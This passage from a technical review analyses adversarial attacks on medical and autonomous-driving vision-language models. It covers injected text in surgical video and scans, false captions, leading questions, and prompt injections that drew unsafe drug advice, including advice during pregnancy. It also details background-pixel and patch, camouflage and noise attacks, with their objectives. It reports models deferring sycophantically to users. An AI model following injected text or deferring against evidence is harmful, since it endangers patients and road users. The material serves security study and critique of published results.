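The two studies used different tasks and injected texts, but the two Gemini versions can be compared more fairly. With the box on screen throughout, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 52 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30. The newer model also sometimes warned that the text in the box did not match the video. This is progress, but a model that gets half its answers wrong under attack is still unsafe. Refusals were also less of an obstacle in the surgical study. Clusmann and colleagues had to exclude Gemini 1.5 because it refused radiology images, whereas both versions accepted all the surgical videos.

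Zhang and colleagues also tested false text on ten clips with bleeding and ten without. On the clips with bleeding, text stating that there was none lowered Qwen's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.42. On the clips without bleeding, text reporting it lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03. A model that always gave the same answer would do badly on only one set of clips, so Qwen was following the text.

A box that imitated ordinary equipment readings misled o4-mini-high as often as the more obvious one: the model's accuracy was 0.50 with each. Surgeons watching the screen might not notice such a box. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these disguised messages cause clinically relevant losses in all four models, but the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak because its accuracy of 0.93 reflects about two wrong answers in 30 runs.

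### Captions and suggestions

*Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) separated misleading cues by where they appeared, using the HEART benchmark. HEART has more than 24,000 test items, about 3,000 of them unaltered. Some items have a false caption printed in the image, some have it in the prompt, and in others a user suggests an answer. The table shows the models' accuracy at classifying whole images, for which random guessing would score 41.67%.

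| Model | No cue | Caption in image | Caption in prompt | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 38.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.2% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 78.8% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 45.4% |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 61.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Aloe-Vision-7B (medical) | 59.6% | 2.3% | 15.0% | 41.6% |

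The scores for printed captions are far below chance, so the models chose the caption's answer almost every time. Lingshu had the highest accuracy without a cue but lost nearly all of it with printed captions. A doctor might also trust a printed label when a scan is ambiguous, but a reader who gave the image any real weight should score above 1%.

The results for user suggestions are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's 38.5% is close to chance, so it may have guessed, or followed the user on some questions and the image on others. A larger, 72-billion-parameter version of Aloe-Vision improved from 63.0% to 75.0% when users made suggestions, possibly because it had learned to rule out suggested answers.

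Guasch-Martí and colleagues built Aloe-Vision-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B, so the last two rows compare a medical model directly with its base. The medical model was more accurate with every type of cue, and the gap was widest for user suggestions. However, it still almost always followed printed captions. These figures are from before the researchers trained the model further to resist misleading cues.

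The advantage did not fully carry over to the larger models. When asked to choose the box around a finding, the 72-billion-parameter Aloe-Vision did slightly worse than its base model with three of the four types of cue, all except a false legend beside the image. Comparing Aloe-Vision with its base therefore gives some evidence that medical training can make a model less likely to follow misleading cues, but not that it reliably makes the model check text against the image.

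Guasch-Martí and colleagues suggest that misleading text affects models less when they locate a finding than when they classify the image. This was true of printed captions, but a user's suggestion reduced most models' accuracy more when they had to choose a box than when they had to classify the image. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 9.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Leading questions

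A question can also steer a model without stating an answer outright. *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on CT and MRI images using questions with helpful, neutral or misleading hints. The table shows their accuracy at detecting abnormalities.

| Model | Helpful | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 88.4% | 44.2% | 27.1% |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 96.1% | 92.9% | 65.7% |
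| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B (medical) | 87.5% | 83.2% | 21.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 50.7% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 55.1% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy halved when neutral hints replaced helpful ones, so its score with helpful hints is weak evidence of its ability to read scans. Ma and colleagues describe large proprietary models as generally more robust, but on this task Hulu-Med-14B was more accurate with misleading hints than GPT-5.2 was with neutral ones. Hulu-Med comes from the same university as the benchmark, which draws on 15 public datasets, so some of the model's advantage could come from having seen the images in training.

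The hints barely changed the smaller HuatuoGPT model's scores, which ranged from 51% to 56%. If the questions had two possible answers, those scores would be close to chance, and the model may have used neither the hints nor the images.

Hulu-Med-14B's resistance did not extend to other questions. Its accuracy at recognising lesion types fell from 87.8% with helpful hints to 27.9% with misleading ones. Misleading visual cues also affected it. Its accuracy at choosing among coloured boxes drawn on the scan fell from 68.9% with a helpful question to 48.9% with a misleading one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell less, from 34.1% to 30.2%, but it was low even with a helpful question, so the smaller drop is not evidence of robustness.

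### Deferring to the user

Deference, which researchers call sycophancy, is sometimes appropriate. A doctor who mentions a patient's earlier surgery gives the model useful information that the scan may not show. Deference becomes a failure when the model abandons, just because someone sounds confident, an answer that the image supports. In one example prompt from *EchoBench* (2025), the user says that several colleagues agreed on a particular diagnosis in similar cases.

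*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models on 4,995 questions that representative models had answered correctly without pressure. Medical models tended to have low initial accuracy and high sycophancy, while GPT-4o was highly robust. DentoBot, a dental model, was most sycophantic when the prompt claimed that other people agreed on the wrong answer.

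This does not show that medical training causes deference, because a less accurate model is probably less certain of its answers and therefore easier to sway. The questions also come from three older collections. Guasch-Martí and colleagues excluded two of them, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, from their own evaluation because they found incorrect reference answers and questions that did not depend on the image. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that accepts the user's correction may be right.

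### False evidence without an image

Text-only models have no image to check a false claim against, so they have to rely on their medical knowledge. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested three commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. Injections succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations that contained them.

Some prompt injections were tailored to the patient's situation and promoted ginseng or opioids. Others cited invented meta-analyses and clinical guidelines to support a dangerous treatment. In conversations about pregnancy, 15 of 18 injections led to unsafe advice, including recommendations for drugs that regulators class as unsuitable during pregnancy. Two models followed the injections every time, and the third did so in all but 6 of 36 conversations. The dangers of these drugs are well known, so a lack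 of knowledge is unlikely to explain all the failures. The models seem to have relied more on the injected text than on their training.

An injection affects only the conversations that contain it, unlike poisoned text in the training data. Medical models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found substantial weaknesses in every model it tested.

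### False findings in the background of a scan

An attacker can also plant a false finding without readable text. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes MedFocusLeak, an attack that alters only the parts of a scan that don't matter for diagnosis.

The attacker has GPT-4 make a few small changes to the correct findings, such as replacing "left" with "right". They write these false findings on a blank image, then refine both the image and the wording to have a strong effect on a model. The resulting image is the target. MedSAM then outlines the important part of the scan, and the attack selects the ten largest square patches outside it. Over 300 steps, it changes the pixels in these patches by up to 16/255 to move the scan's embedding towards the target's. The encoder then represents the scan much as it would a picture of the false findings, although a person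 looking at the scan sees no words.

The lesion is still visible, so a second part of the attack tries to draw the model's attention away from it. If A_fg is the total attention on the important region and A_bg the total on the altered background, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{fg}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}$$

With 80% of the attention on the lesion and 20% on the background, the log of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. Reversing the shares gives −1.39. The attention comes from a layer where image and text interact, but the four public models that Ghosh and colleagues used to build the attack are CLIP encoders, which have no such layer. It is therefore unclear from the description which model supplied the attention values.

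The attack needs no access to the target's weights. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on six VLMs with 1,000 images, mostly radiology scans and skin images. They asked each model to describe the original and altered versions of each image, and GPT-4 scored the change in the description from 0 to 1. For a high score, the description had to change a diagnostic detail but keep the same type of scan. A second score measured how similar the two images were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a medical version of CLIP.

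The medical attack score (MAS) combines the two. Ghosh and colleagues define it as a weighted geometric mean, which with their equal weights is

$$\text{MAS} = \sqrt{\text{text score} \times \text{image similarity}}$$

The general model InternVL had a text score of 0.79 and a similarity of 0.85. The square root of their product is 0.82, but the reported MAS is 0.672, which is the product itself. The main results all use the product, so their ranking is unaffected. At least one supplementary table uses the square root, so readers can't compare its scores with the main results.

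| Model | Type | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL | general, open weights | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | general, open weights | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | medical | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | general, closed | 0.408 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro thinking | general, closed, reasoning | 0.408 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical, reasoning | 0.340 |

The judge compared the two descriptions with each other, not with the correct diagnosis, so an altered image that happened to correct a mistake could also count as a success. A MAS of 0.408 therefore does not mean that 41% of diagnoses became wrong. Ghosh and colleagues write that MedFocusLeak nearly doubled the best earlier score on GPT-5, which they give as 0.225. Their results table lists an earlier attack at 0.33, so the improvement was closer to a quarter.

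BioMedLlama-Vision looks more robust than the two open general models only because of its result on mammograms, where it scored 0.24 compared with 0.74 for InternVL (a higher score means the attack did more damage). On chest X-rays, CT and MRI, it scored higher than both general models.

The attention step seems important to the attack. Without it, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on Qwen and from 0.39 to 0.24 on Gemini. The claim that the changes are imperceptible has weaker support. Three medical interns gave the altered images an average quality score of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant noticeable but still readable and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. The attack also needs enough background to alter, so Ghosh and colleagues expect it to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue fills most of the image.

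### Whether reasoning protects a model

Ghosh and colleagues infer from the low scores of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini that models designed to reason before answering are more resistant. But these models also differ from InternVL in size, training and image encoder. The attack relies on transfer from CLIP, so a model whose encoder resembles CLIP should be easier to attack whether or not it reasons. Hu and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA also worked much better with a matching encoder.

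GPT-5 scored the same as Gemini, although Ghosh and colleagues do not list it among the reasoning models. This does not refute their explanation, because GPT-5 can also reason before it answers. The score fits equally well with the idea that closed models are harder targets because attackers can't inspect their encoders.

Reasoning offered little protection from false captions. GLM-4.5V and MiMo-VL, which reason before answering, each fell to 0.3% accuracy when the false caption was in the image. In the surgical tests, the reasoning model o4-mini-high was among the most vulnerable.

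Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by giving the same models two kinds of prompt. One asked directly whether a clip showed bleeding. The other gave the model worked examples and had it first assess the colour, flow, source and amount of fluid. On clips that showed bleeding and carried a false message throughout, the step-by-step prompt changed accuracy as follows.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
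|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 42% | 67% |
| o4-mini-high | 50% | 37% |

The gains for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen could come from the worked examples as well as from the reasoning. Each figure is based on only ten clips, each shown three times.

The intermediate steps were often wrong too, especially the assessments of flow and amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false text disrupts perception rather than just the final answer. But the model also generates these steps as text, so the answer suggested by the false text could have influenced them. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal representations to find out whether the visual information had changed. Testing the claim about MedFocusLeak directly would be simpler, because researchers could run the attack on one model with its reasoning turned on and then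 off.

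## Patches and camouflage against driving vision-language models

Most attacks on medical models alter a still image before the model processes it. A driving model receives a stream of images from a moving camera. An attacker at the roadside has no access to that stream and can only change something in the camera's view, such as a poster, a road sign or the paint on another car.

### What a roadside pattern has to survive

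An adversarial poster has to work at different angles and sizes, because both change in the camera image as the car approaches. The poster looks about three times as wide from 10 metres as from 30. It also has to work in many frames, because a driving system can ignore one odd answer among several sensible ones. The pattern must still work after printing, which loses some colours and fine detail. The attacker doesn't know how the car's software phrases its prompts to the model, and usually doesn't know which model the car runs.

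Expectation over transformations (EoT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2018, prepares a pattern for changing conditions. The attacker looks for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ L\big( f(T(x,\delta)),\, y^* \big) \big]$$

Here x is the scene, δ is the pattern, f is the model and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. T places the pattern in the scene under one set of conditions, such as a certain size, angle and brightness, and 𝒯 is the range of conditions. L measures how far the output is from y*, so a lower value is better for the attacker. In practice, the attacker draws a few random conditions at each step and averages the results.

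Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from 10 metres, 2.0 from 20 metres and 3.0 from 30 metres, and another has losses of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from the same distances. An attacker who tested only from 10 metres would choose the first pattern, but an attacker using EoT would choose the second, because its average loss is 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the first.

EoT prepares the pattern only for conditions that the attacker thought to include. The same averaging can also cover different frames, questions or models.

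### Noise in the camera images

The first attacks designed for driving VLMs added noise to the digital images. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADvLM, a white-box attack that applies one noise pattern to a whole driving sequence. It optimises the pattern over shifted views of the scene and over several wordings of the same question, written by GPT-4V. For video models, it works on the frames where the model's attention differs most. The noise budget is a tenth of the pixel range (about 26/255), more than three times the 8/255 that Hu and colleagues used against CLIP.

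ADvLM lowered the score of DriveLM, a driving VLM, from 56.55 to 39.58 with one wording per question. The table shows how much the score fell when the researchers tested more wordings.

| Wordings per question | Drop under PGD | Drop under ADvLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.06 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 7.65 | 11.01 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 6.62 |

ADvLM did better than PGD when the wording of the question varied, but it still lost about three-fifths of its effect with five wordings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it stays highly effective under such variation, but the loss means the attack is much weaker when the attacker can't predict the question, even with full access to the model. Against Dolphins, ADvLM hardly improved on PGD, lowering the score from 42.63 to 32.99, while PGD lowered it to 33.60.

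The attack was much weaker without access to the target model's weights. Noise built on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.49 points, and noise built on DriveLM lowered Dolphins' score by 3.09 points.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAD, an attack designed for this black-box setting. GPT-4o starts with a dangerous plan, such as accelerating, and writes a false description of the scene that would justify it, such as a green light. The attack then uses the publicly available CLIP model to move the image's embedding towards that description and away from the original image's embedding. It also tries to reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe.

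With the same budget as ADvLM, CAD lowered Dolphins' score from 44.88 to 34.67 and DriveLM's from 53.55 to 46.32. The score of GPT-4o, a general model, fell more than either, from 47.61 to 33.90.

In both teams' closed-loop tests, the noise changed how the simulated car drove as well as what the model wrote. The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a VLM called LMDrive controlling the car. ADvLM raised the score for collisions with other vehicles from 0.832 to 2.954, compared with 1.454 under PGD. CAD lowered the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 49.29 to 39.99.

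### Patches and painted cars

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) confines the change to a patch and optimises its position, shape and content together. It uses GPT-4o to choose a plausible surface in the scene. The attack starts with a large area there and shrinks it to the permitted size, using the gradient to decide which parts to keep.

GPT-4o also generates a target image, such as one with a stop sign. The attack changes the patch until several public encoders give the whole scene an embedding similar to the target's. It also matches the scene to the target on the strongest patterns among the embeddings of individual image squares. To help the patch transfer, the attack repeatedly crops and enlarges the scene but always keeps the patch in view, since a crop without the patch gives no gradient. EoT makes the patch more robust to changing conditions.

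Guo and colleagues tested PhysPatch on 992 photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They tried to make models respond to a stop sign that was not there. The table compares PhysPatch with DAPatch, an older patch attack, and FOA-Attack, a recent attack on general VLMs.

| Model | DAPatch | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 8.8% | 30.9% | 38.4% |
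| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

FOA-Attack already achieved most of the improvement over the older patch, and PhysPatch added between 1 and 7.5 points. This suggests that better methods for choosing the patch's content matter more than its placement and shape.

These results come from digital photographs and general models. Guo and colleagues left out Dolphins and DriveLM because they consider such models overfitted to narrow datasets. That criticism may be fair, but without those models the experiment can't show whether driving VLMs are easier or harder to fool with a patch than general ones.

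A flat patch is hard to see from the side, so *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) optimises a texture for the whole surface of a car. The attack, UCA, uses a renderer to compute how each change to the texture would alter the camera image. It then adjusts the texture to push the embeddings in Dolphins' encoder and projection layer away from those of the ordinary car. It averages over different crops and scales, as in EoT. The objective contains no question or target answer, so the texture doesn't depend on a particular prompt.

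In images from the CARLA simulator, the UCA camouflage succeeded on 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests. Its average was 54%, compared with 24% for the best earlier camouflage. A car plans from what it perceives, so it is odd that planning failed so much more often than perception. The criteria for success may have been stricter in some tests than in others.

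UCA also beat a digital PGD attack, which averaged 7%. But the PGD attack had a perturbation budget, while UCA's texture could replace all of the car's paint, so the result doesn't show that physical attacks are stronger in general.

The camera positions are a bigger problem. The images show the painted car from 5 or 10 metres away, and a car moving at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds. The success rate had already fallen from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres.

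The camera also looked down at angles of 22.5°, 45° or 67.5°. At 10 metres, even the lowest angle puts the camera almost 4 metres above its target (10 × sin 22.5° ≈ 3.8), far higher than the camera on an ordinary car. The attack weakened as the angle decreased, so it was least effective from the viewpoints closest to a driver's. Kong and colleagues attacked only Dolphins and acknowledge that UCA works mainly in white-box settings.

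### When a change of wording counts as success

The newest of these attacks again uses digital noise, but it targets movement. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes a two-stage transfer attack on video, built on public models. The first stage alters objects such as cars in 60 selected frames so that the images match accurate captions less closely. The second alters the moving regions so that a video encoder produces less similar representations of neighbouring frames.

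Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested it on 800 videos from the BDD100K driving collection and 85 scenes from nuScenes. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

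The results only weakly support the researchers' conclusions that the attack on movement exploits an additional weakness and that specialisation in driving may make Dolphins more robust. The second stage adds noise on top of the first, and on BDD100K it lowered the structural similarity between original and altered frames from 0.93 to 0.82. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra noise. A comparison with the same amount of extra noise that did not target movement would separate the two effects.

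The definition of success is also weak. An attack counts as successful if the word overlap between the model's descriptions before and after it is below 0.5. Overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number that appear in either. "The car should brake because the light is red" and "The car should accelerate because the light is green" share six of ten words, an overlap of 0.6, so this dangerous reversal would count as a failed attack. A harmless rewording with few words in common would count as a success.

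A model that has learned a standard way of describing traffic could look robust even if the attack changed the meaning of its description. In one example that Bin Jahlan and colleagues count as a successful attack, Dolphins first described a car moving forward and stopping, and then a car driving forward. The overlap between the two descriptions was 0.27, but that score alone doesn't show whether the car's next action would have been less safe.

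In Kong and colleagues' tests, a random texture on the car lowered the average score for similarity to the original text from 1.00 to 0.60 but caused no failures in planning, prediction or perception, so a change in wording does not necessarily indicate a failure. Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked about each clean video only once, so it is unclear how much the answers would have varied without any attack.

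### Posters that transfer between driving models

Cars running many different models would pass the same roadside poster, so it matters whether a patch built for one model also works on others. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues at Clemson University (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, built patches on three driving VLMs and tested each patch on all three. The models were Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which combine images and language in different ways.

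The experiment used two scenes in CARLA. In the crosswalk scene, a car approaches a pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the patch is on a bus shelter to the left. The patch is visible from about 30 metres and fills 5% to 7% of the image's width when the car is 10 metres from the crosswalk. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating on the grounds that the road is clear. In the highway scene, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a billboard is visible from about 80 metres. The attacker wants the model to recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

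The search uses no gradients. In each of 150 rounds, it tries 20 random changes to the patch in both directions and moves the patch towards those that bring the model's answer closer to the target sentence. This takes about 6,000 queries per patch, or 30,000 if the model must answer separately for each of the five EoT views. The transformations cover shifts of up to five pixels and small changes in brightness and contrast. They exclude changes in size or angle, so the patch's success over a whole approach is somewhat surprising.

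The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the crosswalk first and the highway second.

| Patch built on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% / 78.3% | 58.3% / 61.7% | 62.1% / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% / 64.2% | 84.4% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% / 68.1% | 72.1% / 74.3% | 71.7% / 73.9% |

Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73% to 91%. A transfer rate is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the model used to build the patch:

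$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{ij}}{\text{ASR}_{ii}}$$

The transfer rate is a patch's attack success rate (ASR) on the model under attack, j, divided by its ASR on the model used to build it, i. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's patch succeeded 65.2% of the time on Dolphins and 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD itself, so its transfer rate was 65.2 / 71.7 = 0.91. OmniDrive's patch succeeded more often on LeapVAD (68.5%) than LeapVAD's patch did on Dolphins, but its transfer rate was only 68.5 / 84.4 = 0.81 because it succeeded 84.4% of the time on OmniDrive itself.

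Two of the published transfer rates appear to be wrong. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD itself, so the formula gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01. The published rate is 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. The highway rate has the same error and was published as 0.87, although the formula gives 1.01. Correcting both raises the average transfer rate from 0.815 to 0.84 at the crosswalk and from 0.833 to 0.85 on the highway.

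A single patch optimised on all three models together succeeded 64.3% of the time on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. An attacker with access to several open models could therefore prepare one poster that works fairly well on all of them.

The effects lasted for much of the approach. At the crosswalk, transferred patches pushed the answer in the intended direction in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames, compared with 78.5% to 89.1% when patches were used on the model they were made for. A majority vote over recent frames would not help much if a real system were wrong this often.

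Fernandez and colleagues also define the success rates in the table as shares of frames, so it is unclear how these frame rates differ from them. Each combination of patch and model had five trials of 8 to 12 frames, and neighbouring frames look alike, so small differences between the models mean little.

Fernandez and colleagues also measured how often each model recommended an unsafe action without a patch, but they don't report the results. If a model already recommended accelerating in 20% of clean crosswalk frames, the patch would explain fewer of its unsafe recommendations. They don't report a test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place, either.

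The paper describes its tests as closed-loop, but its protocol scores the models' recommendations on frames from recorded approaches, which makes it closer to an open-loop test. The results show that the patches changed the models' advice, but they don't show how often a car following that advice would have hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

### Whether a shared encoder explains the transfer

Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer between models to shared image encoders. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD as models with CLIP-based encoders and argue that OmniDrive's EVA-CLIP encoder partly isolates it. This would fit the idea that models inherit weaknesses from a common base model, but three models are too few to test it, and they also differ in their language models, their training data and the way they connect images to text.

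The corrected transfer rates point the other way. The table averages the two directions for each pair of models at the crosswalk.

| Pair | Published rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and LeapVAD | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OmniDrive and LeapVAD | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Dolphins and OmniDrive | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the correction, attacks transferred best between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which are supposed to have dissimilar encoders. The correction also makes OmniDrive the model most vulnerable to patches built on the other models. These patches transfer to it at an average rate of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. The highway results show the same pattern.

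The grouping is doubtful in any case. Fernandez and colleagues list CLIP ViT-L/14 as Dolphins' encoder but Qwen-VL-7B, a complete VLM, as LeapVAD's. The two may be related, but they aren't the same encoder. OmniDrive's EVA-CLIP is also related to CLIP, so all three models may have related encoders.

The researchers also attribute 77% to 82% of each model's vulnerability to the image encoder, but they don't explain how they separated its contribution from that of the other components. Even if those figures are right, they would show that the encoders are weak without establishing that the attacks transfer because the encoders are the same. A better test would compare several driving models that share a language model and training data and differ only in their encoders.

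CAD gives some indirect support to the shared-encoder explanation, since its attacks, built with public CLIP, degraded the performance of several VLMs. But they also degraded the performance of GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public. The safest conclusion is that patches can transfer between these three driving models, for reasons that remain unknown.

### Tests with real vehicles

Two of these six studies report tests with a moving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tested the ADvLM attack on an experimental autonomous vehicle in daylight, with Dolphins following the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs under attack and in none of 10 clean runs. It gave a warning and started braking within half a second in only two of those seven runs. The attack was still digital, because the researchers added the noise directly to the camera's output.

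Wang and colleagues printed their patches. Guo and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both describe CAD as a digital attack, but it was also tested physically. For that test, the researchers attached patches to a stop sign and another vehicle on a small indoor-style track, then ran two small robot cars, a JetBot and a LIMO. The Dolphins model chose a high-level action such as "keep going straight", and a LLaMA language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles.

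Each car drove three routes three times with the patches and three times without. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 when there were. The JetBot drove past the stop sign, and the LIMO hit the other vehicle.

The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment compared the patch only with no patch, and a random pattern of the same size might also have confused the model or hidden part of the sign. The cars also failed more than a quarter of their runs before the attack, and neither Dolphins nor LLaMA had extra training for the task. A full-size car's camera would capture the patch from farther away and at higher speed, and the car might have radar or other sensors that could detect the obstacle.

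Both vehicle experiments used Dolphins, as did every other study here except PhysPatch. The physical evidence that a printed patch can make a VLM-controlled robot crash therefore comes from one older driving model on a small track.

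## Corrupted instructions, reasoning and trajectories in driving models

The patch studies mostly measured what a driving VLM wrote about a scene, and sometimes a change in wording was the only evidence that an attack had worked. A reasoning VLA such as Alpamayo both writes an explanation and plans a path, so researchers can measure the damage to each and test whether damage to one predicts damage to the other. These models also take text instructions, and a misspelt or misleading instruction can disturb them without any change to the camera images.

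### Text in, text and a path out

Jeon and colleagues found that the released code for Alpamayo 1 always uses the same two sentences as the model's text input. One is a statement that the model is a driving assistant, and the other is a request for its reasoning followed by the future trajectory. Neither includes a destination, but Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, such as an order to turn at a junction.

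A human or automatic supervisor could read the model's explanation, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", and intervene if it leaves out a pedestrian. This check works only if the explanation is also wrong when the path is wrong.

### Misspelt prompts for Alpamayo

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) ran a black-box test of both versions of Alpamayo, corrupting only the text input. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and altered characters, aiming to preserve the meaning.

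To score the reasoning, a separate language model split each explanation into four parts. In the example above, these are the object (the lead vehicle), its relation to the car (the distance between them), the implication (a risk of collision) and the planned action (slowing down). The scoring model then rated, from 0 to 1, how far each part differed from the driving model's explanation for the correct prompt. An attack succeeded if the rating passed a threshold. The researchers also counted cases where the driving model wrote no explanation or one at least twice as long. Longer explanations matter because Alpamayo 1's response time rose in proportion to the length of its reasoning.

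For the path, they measured the extra error

$$e = d(\tau', \tau_{\text{human}}) - d(\tau_0, \tau_{\text{human}})$$

where τ′ is the path planned with the corrupted prompt, τ₀ the path planned with the correct one, τ_human the path the human driver took, and d the average distance between two paths. In open-loop tests, an attack succeeded if e was more than 1 metre. If the clean path was 0.9 metres from the driver's and the corrupted one 2.1 metres, e would be 1.2 metres and the attack would succeed. A corrupted path that passed the driver's on the other side, at the same average distance as the clean one, would have e = 0 and count as a failure.

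### A hundred tries per scene

The open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes. For each one, the researchers tried up to 100 random corruptions and stopped when one succeeded. The table shows the success rates and, for the scenes where the attack succeeded, the change in the collision rate in percentage points. A collision means the planned path overlapped a recorded road user.

| What had to change | Alpamayo 1: success | Alpamayo 1: collisions | Alpamayo 1.5: success | Alpamayo 1.5: collisions |
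|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 76.5% | −0.53 | 43.6% | +1.41 |
| Relation | 88.9% | −0.79 | 62.6% | 0.00 |
| Implication | 85.0% | −0.60 | 52.0% | +0.99 |
| Planned action | 83.2% | −1.36 | 42.9% | +1.19 |
| Reasoning overall | 83.6% | −0.85 | 42.2% | 0.00 |
| Reasoning twice as long | 24.8% | −2.40 | 10.2% | +5.06 |
| No reasoning | 4.7% | +2.22 | 8.8% | +5.75 |
| Path | 33.6% | +5.81 | 11.5% | +10.68 |

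The attack success rate against the reasoning as a whole halved between the two versions, from 83.6% to 42.2%, and the rate against the path fell by two-thirds. Only the rare cases of missing reasoning became more common.

These rates depend heavily on the number of tries. If each corruption had a 1.8% chance of success, 100 tries would succeed at least once in about 84% of scenes, since 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84. The chance must have varied between scenes, with some easy to disturb and others very hard, because the successful searches on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning took 9.4 tries on average, while a constant 1.8% chance would give about 36.

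Repeating the correct prompt 100 times would also produce some changes. Jeon and colleagues explain that Alpamayo chooses each word of its reasoning partly at random and starts each path from random numbers. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report no open-loop control that repeats the correct prompt, so it is unclear how many of the successes came from the corrupted spelling rather than ordinary variation. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the absolute rates, but it is also uncertain because Alpamayo 1.5 may simply vary less from run to run.

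There is some evidence that the corruption itself matters. Between the weakest and strongest corruption tested, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 86.7% against Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning and from 24.8% to 39.2% against its path. Lengthening the prompt from 12 to 51 tokens had a larger effect, raising success against the path from 15.4% to 53.0%. Ordinary variation alone would not produce such a steady increase with the amount of noise.

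### Changed reasoning and collisions

In Alpamayo 1, collisions, the most direct measure of danger, fell slightly when the content of any of the four parts of the reasoning was changed. The planned paths did not become clearly safer, because the minimum time to collision (how close in time the car came to hitting something) also fell, by 5 to 36 milliseconds. Attacks that worsened the path raised collisions by 5.81 points.

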